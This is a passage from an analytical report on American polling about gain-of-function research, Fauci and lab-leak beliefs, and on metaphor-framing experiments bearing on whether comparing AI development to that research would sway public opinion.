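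### Surveys of people who chose to answer

In August 2026 The Epoch Times surveyed its readers about risky virus research. It is a conservative newspaper founded by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government persecutes. Its coverage has been intensely critical of the Chinese Communist Party, including over the origins of COVID-19. Its readers have usually chosen to read it, and those who answered the survey are likely to be the ones who care most about the research. The result is therefore good evidence only about the newspaper's committed readers, however many replied.

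YouGov also relies on people who volunteer to take surveys, but its results are more trustworthy because it chooses whom to interview from a large panel and then adjusts the results to match the population on things like age, education and past vote. In the May 2025 poll, some people's answers counted about five times as much as the average and others' about a twentieth as much. A newspaper can't do this properly for groups that hardly read it. If it has only a handful of Democratic readers, they are unusual Democrats, and giving their answers more weight doesn't make them represent the rest.

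The informal poll that a reader described under Wain-Hobson's essay has the same problem, but it shows how much a harsh description can change people's answers. The reader also reported that half of those polled called "creating a pandemic virus in a lab" a crime, another 20% said it should be banned, 10% found it acceptable under certain circumstances and 20% weren't sure. That is roughly the reverse of the HarrisX result. The numbers themselves are weak evidence, but anyone who wants 70% of people to oppose the research would do better to use that description than the phrase "gain of function".

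### Believing in a lab leak

Polls from the summer of 2021 suggest that the link between believing in a lab leak and wanting a ban is weak, although America's New Majority Project expected widespread belief in a leak to make a ban more popular. In July a majority of Democrats thought the virus had come from a laboratory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*. In June, 52% of Democrats wanted the government to fund gain-of-function research and only 16% were against it. Even if every Democrat who opposed the funding believed in the leak, most of those who believed in it did not oppose the funding.

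People can hold both views for several reasons. They may think that the Wuhan laboratory was careless and that American ones are safer. They may blame the Chinese government for hiding the outbreak, and want sanctions on China more than new rules for scientists. Or they may think someone released the virus from the laboratory on purpose. In the same YouGov poll that America's New Majority Project cited for belief in a laboratory origin, Americans thought by 46% to 34% that someone had definitely or probably released it intentionally. To people who believe that, the pandemic was an attack, and banning risky experiments in American universities would do nothing to prevent another.

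People can also want tighter control without believing in a lab leak. About four in five of the experts Ackerman and colleagues surveyed thought the virus had probably come from nature. Wain-Hobson noted that a majority of the experts wanted stronger governance measures whether the pandemic had begun in nature or in a laboratory.

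## Which groups know the phrase and oppose the research

Awareness of the phrase and opposition to the research vary by party, ideology and age, so neither is broad. Republicans are 20 points more likely than Democrats to say they know the phrase and about twice as likely to oppose the research. Age, sex and race make less difference than politics.

### Who says they know the phrase

In the May 2026 poll by Rasmussen Reports, 50% of Republicans, 30% of Democrats and 33% of other voters said they were familiar with gain-of-function research. Familiarity varied more by ideology, from 54% of conservatives to 29% of moderates and 26% of liberals.

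Voters who strongly approved of President Trump were the most likely to say they were familiar with the research, at 65%, compared with 40% of those who somewhat approved. The share was 15% among voters who somewhat disapproved of him and 26% among those who strongly disapproved. People with strong feelings about Trump probably follow political news more closely, and most of them may have come across the phrase there.

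The party gap comes almost entirely from people who said they were somewhat familiar with the research, an answer chosen by 32% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats. Nearly equal shares of Republicans (18%) and Democrats (15%) said they were very familiar with it. Republicans with no special interest in virology may have picked up the phrase from conservative media. Only 7% of liberals said they were very familiar with the research, compared with 24% of conservatives, so many of the Democrats who said they were very familiar must be moderates or conservatives.

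Other differences are smaller. Men (44%) were more likely than women (31%) to say they were familiar with the research, and voters aged 65 and over (44%) were more likely to say so than those under 30 (32%). Among both White and Black voters, 36% said they were familiar with it, compared with 41% of Hispanic voters.

Among voters familiar with the phrase, about 44% are Republicans, 28% are Democrats and 28% belong to neither party. These estimates come from multiplying each party's familiarity by its share of the sample. An advocate who uses the phrase without explaining it will therefore be understood by a mixed audience with more Republicans than Democrats.

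### Why the breakdowns are less precise

The poll's margin of error is 3.0 points for the full sample of 1,060 people and about 5.2 points for the roughly 350 Republicans in it. If a pollster interviews *n* people at random, and a share *p* of the population holds some view, the result will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true share in 95% of such polls. The margins here use *p* = 0.5, as pollsters usually do, because the margin is widest when the population is evenly split. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, a group a third the size has a margin about 1.7 times as wide.

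Pollsters sometimes publish the wider margins of error for subgroups. Research!America (2025), a group that campaigns for medical research, reported a margin of 4.9 points for groups of about 400 people, compared with 3.1 points for the whole survey.

The margin of error on a gap between two groups is larger than the margin on either group's figure, because both figures can be off. For two groups of about 350, it is roughly seven points. The 20-point gap in familiarity between Republicans and Democrats is real, though it could be anywhere from 13 to 27 points. The three-point gap between Democrats and unaffiliated voters could easily be chance.

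The formula also assumes a simple random sample, but weighting answers to match the population somewhat reduces precision. YouGov accounted for this in its May 2025 poll of 1,140 people, reporting a margin of 3.8 points instead of the formula's 2.9. A similar adjustment would give a margin of about seven points for the 337 Republicans who answered its question on gain-of-function research.

### Who opposes the research

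Three national polls allow a comparison of opposition by party. The HarrisX figures are 100% minus the share who wanted the research to continue.

| Poll | Answer that counts as opposition | Republicans | Democrats | Neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, June 2021 | The government should not fund it | 44% | 16% | 36% |
| HarrisX, June 2021, from Schulte | It should stop, even if cures come more slowly | 42% | 23% | 34% |
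| YouGov, May 2025 | Support restricting it | 49% | 20% | 34% |

Republicans opposed the research most and Democrats least in every poll, and the distance between them was never less than 19 points.

Republicans were still far from united. In the June 2021 Rasmussen Reports poll, 24% of them wanted the government to fund the research and 32% weren't sure. Together they make up 56%, close to the 58% of Republicans who told HarrisX later that month that researchers should continue, so the undecided Republicans seem to have followed the national pattern and sided with the researchers. The corresponding figures for voters in neither party were also close, at 64% and 66%, but those for Democrats were further apart, at 84% and 77%. The two Republican figures could also differ because some conservatives support the research but not government funding for it.

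By contrast, 52% of Democrats wanted the government to fund gain-of-function research in June 2021, and 59% opposed restricting it in 2025. An advocate who tells a Democratic audience that AI development is like gain-of-function research may be comparing it to something most of them would support if asked.

People who voted for Trump in 2024 were the only large group in these polls with a clear majority against the research. Of these voters, 59% told YouGov they supported restrictions and 24% opposed them. Republicans as a whole supported restrictions by 49% to 34%. Independents were almost evenly divided, with 34% in favour and 38% against.

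Some of that support may be loyalty to Trump, whose administration was behind most of the policies on YouGov's list. Republicans were 29 points more likely than Democrats to support restrictions on gain-of-function research. The gap was about the same for two policies unrelated to viruses, at 30 points for a presidential commission on religious liberty and 28 points for ending the Energy Star labels on appliances. This suggests that many people were answering as supporters or opponents of the president. But restricting gain-of-function research was far from the most partisan item, since the gap was 64 points for cutting federal funds to cities that shelter undocumented immigrants.

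YouGov also found that people under 30 opposed restrictions by 51% to 26%, and Black respondents by 55% to 24%. Hispanic respondents supported them by 45% to 33%, but only 180 answered, so the margin of error is about ten points. Men were more likely than women to support restrictions (39% to 30%), though 44% of each opposed them.

No pollster has published the share of people who both know the phrase and oppose the research. These are the only people whose existing hostility an advocate could use without first explaining anything. Party breakdowns give a rough range. If 50% of Republicans know the phrase and 49% want restrictions, at most 49% are in both groups, and about 25% would be if knowing the phrase were unrelated to opposing the research. For Democrats, the maximum is 20%, and the estimate assuming no relationship is 6%. These figures indicate only scale, because they combine two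 polls taken a year apart and rely on people's own reports of what they know.

### How far the issue is about Fauci

In June 2021 only about one voter in twenty opposed government funding for the research without also disbelieving Fauci.

Party politics predicted opinions of Fauci as well as views on the funding did. Among voters who strongly disapproved of Joe Biden, then president, 84% disbelieved Fauci, the same share as among opponents of the funding. Among those who strongly approved of Biden, 79% believed Fauci. By party, 66% of Republicans, 51% of unaffiliated voters and 23% of Democrats disbelieved him.

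In April 2020, about eight in ten Americans trusted Fauci for information on the pandemic, including similar shares of Republicans and Democrats, according to a KFF poll cited in a Washington Post article that Political Wire quoted in *The Evolving Perceptions of Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026). By the time the phrase reached most voters, in 2021, he had become a partisan figure.

People who say they know about gain-of-function research are more likely to disbelieve Fauci. In the Rasmussen Reports breakdowns for May 2026, 57% of those very familiar with the research thought he had not told the truth about the funding, compared with 35% of those not at all familiar with it. This difference doesn't show that learning about the research turns people against Fauci or against the research itself.

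The undecided voters account for most of that difference. Among voters not at all familiar with the research, 35% weren't sure whether Fauci had told the truth, compared with 4% of the very familiar. Leaving out the undecided, 60% of the very familiar and 54% of the not at all familiar disbelieved him, a gap that could be chance in groups of this size. So voters who knew the research well were much more likely to have an opinion about Fauci, but the opinions they had were only slightly more hostile, if at all. They were also more likely to believe him, by 38% to 30%.

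Voters who had been to graduate school were more familiar with the research than voters in general, but 52% of them believed Fauci and 31% didn't. An advocate who compares AI development to gain-of-function research when speaking to a highly educated audience can expect many listeners to know the phrase and to think the accusations that made it famous were unfair.

Americans are still divided over Fauci. On 29 July 2026 he declined to answer a Senate committee's questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. In the following weeks, 46% of likely voters wanted him prosecuted for contempt of Congress and 41% didn't, according to Rasmussen Reports' *46% Want Contempt Charges Against Dr. Fauci*. A nationally representative survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of adults were confident that he had given the public trustworthy health information.

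Angus Reid Institute's *Americans more likely to trust Fauci than RFK Jr* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans thought the criticism of Fauci was fair and 36% thought it unfair. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 89% thought it fair. Yet 49% of all Americans thought his advice during the pandemic had been well-intentioned, so some of those who thought the criticism fair may see him as mistaken but well-meaning.

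Suspicion is spread much more evenly across party lines when a pollster doesn't name Fauci. In May 2026, 53% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans and 58% of unaffiliated voters thought it at least somewhat likely that "some U.S. officials" had helped cover up China's role in the pandemic. But only 26% of Democrats thought Fauci had not told the truth about the funding. The questions were about different things, so his name can't explain the whole difference. An advocate who wants Democrats to think of secretive institutions and dangerous work would still probably do better to leave Fauci out, but that is hard with a phrase that became famous because of him.

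Many Democrats also think the virus came from a laboratory. In a December 2022 poll published by America's New Majority Project, 50% of Democrats, 52% of independents and 84% of Republicans said the virus was likely created in a laboratory. The wording probably raised these figures, because the question offered no other origin. When Morning Consult asked people in spring 2023 to choose between a leak and natural spread, 37% of Democrats chose the leak.

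### Outside the United States

Pollsters outside the United States do not appear to have asked the public about gain-of-function research. The closest evidence is on the origin of COVID-19. In March and early April 2023, Morning Consult surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of a number of countries in Latin America and Europe, and in Canada and Australia. *COVID-19 Lab Leak Theory Finds Public Backing* reports that majorities in seven countries believed the virus had leaked from a Chinese laboratory, and that this was the most common answer in five more.

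About three in five adults in Italy, Chile and Colombia believed the virus leaked from a lab, compared with 46% in the United States. About one in five Italians, and one in four Chileans and Colombians, thought it had spread naturally from animals to people. Germans were the most likely to think so, at nearly two in five, and a similar share of them believed in a leak. Belief in natural spread was also fairly common in Canada (33%) and Mexico (31%).

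None of these figures measures opinion of the research. Morning Consult asked where the virus came from, not whether scientists should alter viruses.

The results show that belief in a leak doesn't depend on American party politics. Italians were more likely than Americans to blame a laboratory, even though Italy had no Senate hearings about Fauci. A campaigner in Italy might therefore be able to talk about laboratory accidents without seeming to take a side in an American dispute, though the phrase "gain of function" may mean little to Italians.

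## Whether opinion holds over time and under new information

An opinion can hold over time without holding up when people learn more, and the reverse is also true. A voter who hears nothing about virology for five years may repeat an answer in 2026 that ten minutes of reading would have changed. An advocate who compares AI development to gain-of-function research needs opinion to be stable in both ways.

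No pollster seems to have asked a national sample twice whether the government should ban or fund gain-of-function research. The evidence on change over time therefore comes mainly from polls on whether Fauci told the truth and whether the virus came from a laboratory. Neither question is a good substitute for asking about the research itself. In 2021, many Democrats believed the virus leaked from a laboratory and still wanted the government to fund the research.

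### Belief in Fauci since 2021

The most useful series comes from Rasmussen Reports, which asked likely voters at least three times whether Fauci had told the truth about US government funding for gain-of-function research. *46% of US voters believe Fauci lied over “gain-of-function” virus research* (Faulkner, 2021) gives the June 2021 figures.

| Poll | He told the truth | He did not | Not sure |
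|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 40% | 46% | 15% |
| October 2021 | 33% | 49% | 19% |
| May 2026 | 36% | 43% | 21% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, because a change between two polls has a wider margin of error than either figure alone. If about 40% of people give an answer in each of two polls of 1,000, the margin for the change is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or 4.3 points. Weighting widens it slightly. A change of less than about four points may therefore be only sampling error.

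By that standard, the seven-point fall in belief in Fauci between June and October 2021 was real, as was the six-point fall in disbelief between October 2021 and May 2026. Between June 2021 and May 2026, the four-point difference in belief is borderline, and the three-point difference in disbelief could easily be chance. Rasmussen Reports wrote in 2026 that the finding had "not changed significantly since 2021", which is fair compared with June 2021 but less so compared with October.

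The clearest change over the whole period is the rise in unsure voters, from 15% to 21%. Among those who gave an opinion, 53% disbelieved Fauci in June 2021, 60% in October 2021 and 54% in May 2026, so the October figure looks like a temporary high.

Republicans, the party most hostile to the research, changed more than the total suggests. In June 2021, 66% of them disbelieved Fauci, and in May 2026, 56% did. If about a third of each sample was Republican, the margin of error on that change is around seven points, so the ten-point drop is probably real. Disbelief went from 23% to 26% among Democrats and from 51% to 47% among unaffiliated voters, both within the margin of error. Perhaps some Republicans had stopped thinking about Fauci and moved to "not sure", or the people who call themselves Republicans in 2026 may include many who never followed the 2021 hearings.

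Rasmussen Reports interviewed different people each time, so a flat total could hide many voters changing their minds in opposite directions. The questions that came before this one also differed. In June 2021 respondents had just said whether the government should fund the research, while in May 2026 they had just read a definition of it that Rasmussen Reports took from Fauci's words. This difference could account for a change of a few points in either direction.

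Other measures of suspicion are about as steady. In May 2026, 63% of likely voters thought it likely that American officials had helped cover up China's role in the pandemic, compared with 66% three years earlier.

Trust in Fauci more generally fell sharply before it levelled off. About eight in ten Americans trusted him for information on the pandemic in April 2020, and about five in ten did within two years, according to KFF figures quoted by Political Wire. Most of the drop was among Republicans, only a quarter of whom trusted him by the end. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has tracked confidence in him for longer, but changed its question along the way. In 2021 and 2022, between 63% and 71% were confident in his COVID-19 guidance. The share confident in him on public health in general was 60% in October 2023 and stayed between 54% and 58% from February 2025 to April 2026.

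So most people who turned against Fauci did so early, during the arguments over the pandemic itself. Five years of further accusations about Wuhan changed few minds, at least until the summer of 2026.

### A month of news about the laboratory leak

Belief in the lab-leak theory moved quickly with the news. Morning Consult asked about 2,200 adults which explanation of COVID-19's origin came closest to their own view in late February 2023, just before The Wall Street Journal reported that the Energy Department thought a leak was likely. It asked a similar number again about a week later and at the start of April.

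| | Late February | Early March | Early April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked from a Chinese laboratory | 44% | 51% | 46% |
| Moved naturally from animals | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| Republicans who chose the leak | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Independents who chose the leak | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| Democrats who chose the leak | 32% | 42% | 37% |

With samples this large, a change in the total is likely to be real only if it is about three points or more. The seven-point jump and the five-point fall are both larger than that. The difference between February and April is only two points, so the story had no clear effect on the national total within five weeks.

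Awareness of the report barely changed. Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* found that 49% of adults had heard a lot or some about it in early March, and in April the figure was still 48%. But the rise in belief in a lab leak that followed the report did not last. One possible reason is that people stopped talking about the story and returned to their earlier views. Another is that they learned that the department had only "low confidence" in its view and that other agencies disagreed.

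The undecided share stayed at 31%, which is surprising because a news story would be expected to win over the undecided. The leak explanation gained seven points and natural spread lost eight, so the net movement was from natural spread to the leak. Some of the people who switched presumably had not held their earlier view firmly.

Democrats moved most when the story broke, rising ten points in a week and then losing five. Republicans moved most over the following month, falling ten points to end five points lower than before the story broke. Chance could explain a five-point difference between groups of this size, but not the Republicans' ten-point fall from March.

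Later polls aren't directly comparable with Morning Consult's. In May 2025, a month after the White House launched a website that presented a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin, YouGov found that 57% of Americans thought the virus definitely or probably came from a Chinese laboratory, 17% thought this was false and 25% weren't sure, Mahoning Matters reported. The difference from Morning Consult's 46% may not reflect a change in opinion, because YouGov asked people to judge a single statement, while Morning Consult made them choose between two explanations. People usually agree more with a statement when they aren't offered an alternative.

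### The revelations and hearing of 2026

Events in 2026 gave pollsters a much better chance to test whether news could harden opinion. The CIA whistleblower testified in May. In June Tulsi Gabbard, on her last day as Director of National Intelligence, released declassified material about Fauci's role in the pandemic. The federal funding ban came in July, and on 29 July Fauci appeared before the Senate's homeland security committee, chaired by Rand Paul. According to CIDRAP's *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment during congressional hearing*, Paul argues that Fauci supported gain-of-function research in Wuhan and that this work created the virus, which then escaped by accident.

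Pollsters mostly asked new questions instead of repeating old ones, so they missed the chance to measure whether opinion had changed. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,259 adults between 24 and 28 June, shortly after Gabbard's release of declassified material. The company wrote in *Many Suspect COVID-19 Outbreak Was Not Accidental* that the release had confirmed "the suspicions of many". But its two questions were about whether the pandemic was a secret plan by global elites to reduce the world's population, which 45% thought likely, and whether the vaccines had been necessary or a way for drug companies to make money. The survey therefore doesn't show what respondents thought of the declassified material.

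The August polls were similar. Rasmussen Reports asked whether Fauci should be prosecuted for contempt, and on the 19th it published *Vaccine Miscarriage Risk*, in which two-thirds of voters called it a serious scandal that he had known about potential miscarriage risks from COVID-19 vaccines. It had no earlier figures for either question. The Angus Reid Institute also had only one reading on whom Americans trusted more for public health guidance. In that poll, 35% chose Fauci, 23% chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and 42% chose neither or weren't sure.

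Only the Annenberg Public Policy Center seems to have asked the same question before and after the hearing. In April 2026, 55% of adults were confident that Fauci had given the public trustworthy information about public health. In the center's survey of 4 to 17 August, 50% were confident. The five-point fall is statistically significant, as the center says, but it only narrowly exceeds the margin of error for the change, which is about 4.7 points when the two surveys' margins of 3.5 and 3.2 points are combined.

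Those who turned against Fauci seem to have done so firmly. The share who were "not at all confident" in him rose from 25% to 30%, according to Medical Economics' *Americans still trust Fauci more than Kennedy on public health* (2026). That increase accounts for the whole drop in confidence in him. For the first time since October 2023, as many people lacked confidence in him as had it. Confidence in Kennedy barely changed over the same months, from 37% to 38%, so respondents hadn't simply lost confidence in everyone in public health.

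Fauci may have lost support because of something other than the hearing. The whistleblower, Gabbard's release and the funding ban all came between the two surveys, and the committee voted to hold him in contempt on 6 August, while the second survey was under way.

It is also unclear whether the fall will last, because the center finished its interviews 19 days after the hearing. In 2023, the lab-leak story was still inflating Morning Consult's figures a week after it broke, but not a month later.

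The bigger limitation is that viewers of the hearing could have learned very little about what virologists do or why. *Fauci invokes 5th Amendment in GOP-led hearing about COVID-19 origins* (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026) reports that Fauci left dozens of questions unanswered and claimed his right not to incriminate himself more than a hundred times. Viewers heard an accusation and a refusal to answer it. The hearing probably affected trust in Fauci, a retired official, if it affected opinion at all. Nobody appears to have polled the public about the research itself afterwards, and Rasmussen Reports doesn't appear to have repeated its question on whether he told the truth about the funding.

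### What people thought after reading about the research

One survey asked the same people about the research before and after they learned more. *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The survey took place in 2017, before COVID-19, and the researchers believed it was the first survey of the general public on the subject.

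A survey company recruited adults in Australia and the United States from a large online panel, using quotas to match each population. Of the 604 who finished, the researchers excluded 52 whose work in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement might have biased them, leaving 274 Australians and 278 Americans. Only 23% said they were aware of dual-use research of concern (27% in the United States and 20% in Australia).

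Respondents first answered questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". One question was whether engineering influenza viruses is acceptable, which is very close to gain-of-function research but doesn't use the phrase. Respondents then read, in stages, background information and case studies that the researchers describe as factual and non-partisan, and answered the same questions again.

At the start, 36% found the engineering acceptable, 28% found it unacceptable and 36% were unsure. By the end, 44% found it unacceptable. MacIntyre and colleagues give enough of the counts to work out nearly all of the movement:

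| Answer before reading | People | Kept that answer | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 200 | 127 (64%) | 36 to unacceptable, 37 to unsure |
| Unacceptable | 154 | 134 (87%) | 20 to acceptable or unsure |
| Unsure | 198 | 106 (54%) | 73 to unacceptable, 19 to acceptable |

146 people moved towards disapproval and 39 moved away from it. Of those who began unsure, 37% came to disapprove of the engineering and 10% came to accept it. Some people probably had no real opinion and just answered differently the second time, but such random switching would have gone about equally in both directions.

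Two-thirds of respondents (367 people) gave the same answer before and after. MacIntyre and colleagues describe them as having "fixed views", which is too strong because 106 of them were unsure both times. Of the whole sample, 47% held a definite view and kept it. MacIntyre and colleagues also write in their discussion that a majority found the engineering of pathogens unacceptable at the outset. By their counts 28% did, and the share is a majority only if it includes everyone who was unsure.

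Reading the material also raised people's estimates of the danger. The share who rated the risk of a laboratory accident as high or very high rose from 29% to 42%, and for bioterrorism it rose from 34% to 44%. The largest change was in the share who doubted that laboratories stored engineered viruses safely, which rose from 35% to 52%. Fears for their own health rose much less, from 50% to 55%. Much of what respondents took from the material was that laboratories are careless, as many Americans later concluded from Wuhan.

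Before reading the 2017 material, people's education had no clear effect on how they rated the risks, but afterwards the better educated rated them lower. Men were more likely than women to accept the engineering both before and after reading. In May 2025, when YouGov asked about Trump's policies, American men were more likely than women to want restrictions on gain-of-function research. The questions differ, but a likely reason for the reversal is that the subject had become partisan by then and more men than women vote Republican. A Democrat who read the 2017 material today might think of Rand Paul and resist it, so the effect may not be the same size now.

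The design also has weaknesses. MacIntyre and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without reading anything, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Some respondents may have guessed that the researchers expected them to be more worried the second time. The choice of material can affect answers even if every sentence in it is true, and the lead researcher had already written of "an urgent need for a paradigm shift" in preparing for engineered pathogens. The researchers acknowledge that framing could have biased the results. They measured opinion straight after the reading and didn't check later whether the change lasted, which the 2023 lab-leak polls give some reason to doubt.

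Even so, the survey is the best evidence that people who know little about this research tend to dislike it more when they learn about its dangers. It is weaker evidence that their dislike is firm, because the material mostly supported the view of the 134 opponents who didn't change their minds. It challenged the 200 people who began by accepting the research, and nearly two-thirds of them still accepted it at the end.

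Hearing a good case for the research, including vaccines and cures, would be a comparable test of opponents' views. Undecided people seemed to side with the researchers when HarrisX mentioned cures in June 2021, whereas in 2017 most opposed the research after reading about accidents and bioterrorism. Opponents may be firmer, judging by the HarrisX poll, but nobody has yet asked the same opponents before and after they heard the case for the research.

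## Whether an analogy can carry hostility over to AI

Attitude transfer means that a feeling about one thing carries over to something compared to it. Advertisers rely on it when they put an admired athlete next to a soft drink. An advocate who calls AI development gain-of-function research hopes to transfer hostility in the same way, and usually wants a change in the law as well. Published experiments on metaphors and on AI messages don't appear to have tested that comparison, so the evidence on whether it would work is indirect.

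### Four steps, and how each can fail

The comparison works only on people who know what gain-of-function research is, dislike it, accept that building AI resembles it, and conclude that the government should do what the speaker wants.

Ignorance is the easiest problem to fix, because a speaker can explain gain-of-function research in a sentence. Only 38% of likely voters said in May 2026 that they were familiar with it. But a listener who has just learned of the research has no existing grievance about it that the speaker could turn against AI.

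Some people know about the research and approve of it, which is harder to deal with. If knowing the phrase is unrelated to a person's view of the research, polls by Rasmussen Reports and YouGov imply that about 6% of Democrats know the phrase and want restrictions on the research, while about 18% know it and oppose restrictions. Among Republicans, the shares are about 25% and 17%. These rough numbers suggest that an advocate who uses the phrase alone with Democrats would remind three people of something they approve of for every one who dislikes it.

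Someone may also detest gain-of-function research but see little resemblance between it and AI. Hardly anyone has a use for a more contagious bird flu, while many people use AI at work and find it helpful. The virologist Angela Rasmussen rejects the analogy for the opposite reason, because she thinks the AI companies are reckless and her own field isn't. Someone who likes AI might even conclude from the analogy that gain-of-function research can't be so bad.

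Someone can accept the analogy and still reject the policy conclusion. Borelli, for example, accepts the whole comparison in his Washington Examiner article but rejects a ban on AI development.

The comparison works only on listeners who pass every step. If 38% of the audience know of the research, a third of those dislike it, half of those accept the likeness to AI, and half of those draw the speaker's conclusion, it works on about 3% of the audience. The two halves are guesses, but more generous guesses would still give a small share.

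Explaining the research brings *k* close to 100% and may raise *d* too. In the 2017 survey by MacIntyre and colleagues, 44% of people found engineering influenza viruses unacceptable after reading about the dangers. With *k* near 100%, *d* at 44% and the other two factors still at one half each, the comparison would work on about 11% of people. Nearly all of the increase comes from the explanation, which doesn't require the phrase "gain-of-function".

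### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

The best-known evidence that a comparison can change what people want done comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). The two psychologists gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

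Of those who read about crime described as a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or tougher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about it as a virus. The others mostly wanted to deal with causes such as poverty and bad schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, while most cited the statistics.

The psychologists then tested adults online with reports that differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus". The gap was almost as large, with 71% proposing enforcement after reading "beast" and 54% after reading "virus". But the word had to be part of a claim about crime. When participants instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor, 64% and 65% proposed enforcement.

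The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. In another version of the experiment, participants chose which of four subjects to investigate further. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who read "virus". When it came in the last sentence, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found no effect. They think an early metaphor shapes how people take in what follows.

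If that is right, an advocate gains little by mentioning gain-of-function research somewhere in a speech about AI. The advocate would have to say explicitly, and early in the speech, that AI development is like gain-of-function research.

These experiments are a poor match for attitude transfer in one respect. People already thought crime was bad, so the metaphors could change only the remedy they favored. The results are evidence about how metaphors affect policy conclusions, but they don't show that dislike of a virus or a beast can make people dislike something they had nothing against.

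A listener who hears about viruses may think of monitoring and safeguards for AI before thinking of prohibition, which should also worry anyone who wants a ban. Before the main experiments, 28 people described how they would deal with a literal virus or a literal wild beast in a city. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, develop a vaccine and teach people better hygiene, while those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it. But the gain-of-function comparison also brings scientists to mind, and a listener who thinks of them may be readier to shut a laboratory down.

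### A failed replication and the reply

In a later study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*) had participants choose from a list of measures instead of writing their own, and again reported that the metaphor swayed them. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014, *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning*) repeated this design four times and found no such effect.

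They added a neutral version in which crime was "a problem", and wrote a second text without phrases such as "regain its strength", which might have reinforced the metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences both before and after the reading, to see whether they changed. The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans.

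Steen and colleagues asked participants to rank five measures and counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement, for a score from 0 to 2. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for people who read about a beast, 1.09 for those who read about a virus and 1.10 for those who read about a problem. Enforcement was the first choice of 53% of the beast group, 55% of the virus group and 56% of the problem group. Each group had about 340 people, so a gap of 17 points, like the one in the 2011 one-word experiment, would have been obvious, but a gap of four or five points could have gone unnoticed.

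The content of the crime report did move people towards enforcement, but the metaphor had no detectable further effect. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. If AI is similar, an account of what the companies are doing might persuade people just as well without a comparison to virology.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that most of the new experiments were too small. They also doubted that "problem" was a neutral word, since it makes the sentence less vivid as well as less metaphorical. Their main objection was that Steen and colleagues had used an old classification that counted neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five measures, as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated these programmes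 at 59 in 2011, but a new group rated them at 37 in 2014.

The two psychologists combined the relevant part of the large replication with a new experiment of their own and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. Enforcement was the first choice of 34% of people who had read about crime as a beast and 30% of those who had read about it as a virus. Under the old classification, the metaphors had seemed to have the opposite effect. The new classification is probably better, but the result is fragile because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

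They then dropped neighbourhood watch and had 521 people choose between more street patrols and better schools. Among those who read about a beast, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read about a virus. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it was much smaller than the difference between the parties, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011 the psychologists had written that a single metaphor could produce larger differences than party did.

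A German replication had a similarly borderline result. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave a translation of the original report to students and graduates and analysed 115 answers. Those who read about a beast proposed enforcement more often, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction. About a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included these answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

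A metaphor most likely shifts opinion on policy by a few points or not at all. The early gaps of 17 or 18 points were probably sampling flukes or depended on conditions that nobody has identified.

One condition Steen and colleagues discuss is whether people need the metaphor to understand the subject. Crime is familiar, so people don't need to hear it called a beast or a virus to understand it. AI might be different, because many people have little idea how companies develop it. But a metaphor usually explains something unfamiliar through something familiar, and comparing AI development to gain-of-function research does the reverse. Most Americans have heard of AI, while a majority of likely voters say they aren't familiar with gain-of-function research.

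Brugman, Burgers and Vis, in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, point out that earlier reviews of this research concentrated on metaphors in single words and largely neglected whole concepts. Calling AI development "gain-of-function research" makes the comparison in a phrase. An article like Borelli's develops it into a concept by going through laboratories, experts, leaks and regulation in turn, and the beast and virus experiments are a weaker guide to the effect of such an article.

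### When the other side answers

Participants in the crime experiments read one report and heard from nobody else. In public, AI companies and their allies would answer back.

Political scientists have tested this by giving adults and college students competing arguments about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the arguments' influence but didn't remove it. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people encountered it. Advocates therefore can't expect repetition to make a comparison persuasive if listeners find it weak.

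These effects also fade with time. When researchers separated opposing messages by days or weeks, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the earlier one had worn off. People who had thought hard about the first message were more likely to stick with it. News in early 2023 about a laboratory leak had a similarly brief effect on Americans' beliefs about the pandemic's origin.

The gain-of-function comparison is unusually open to rebuttal, because opponents can say either that AI is nothing like a virus or that the virologists did nothing wrong. An advocate who brings up Wuhan may have to spend the rest of the debate on bat coronavirus research, while someone who simply warns that AI systems may become hard to control has to defend only a claim about AI.

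### What messages about AI have done

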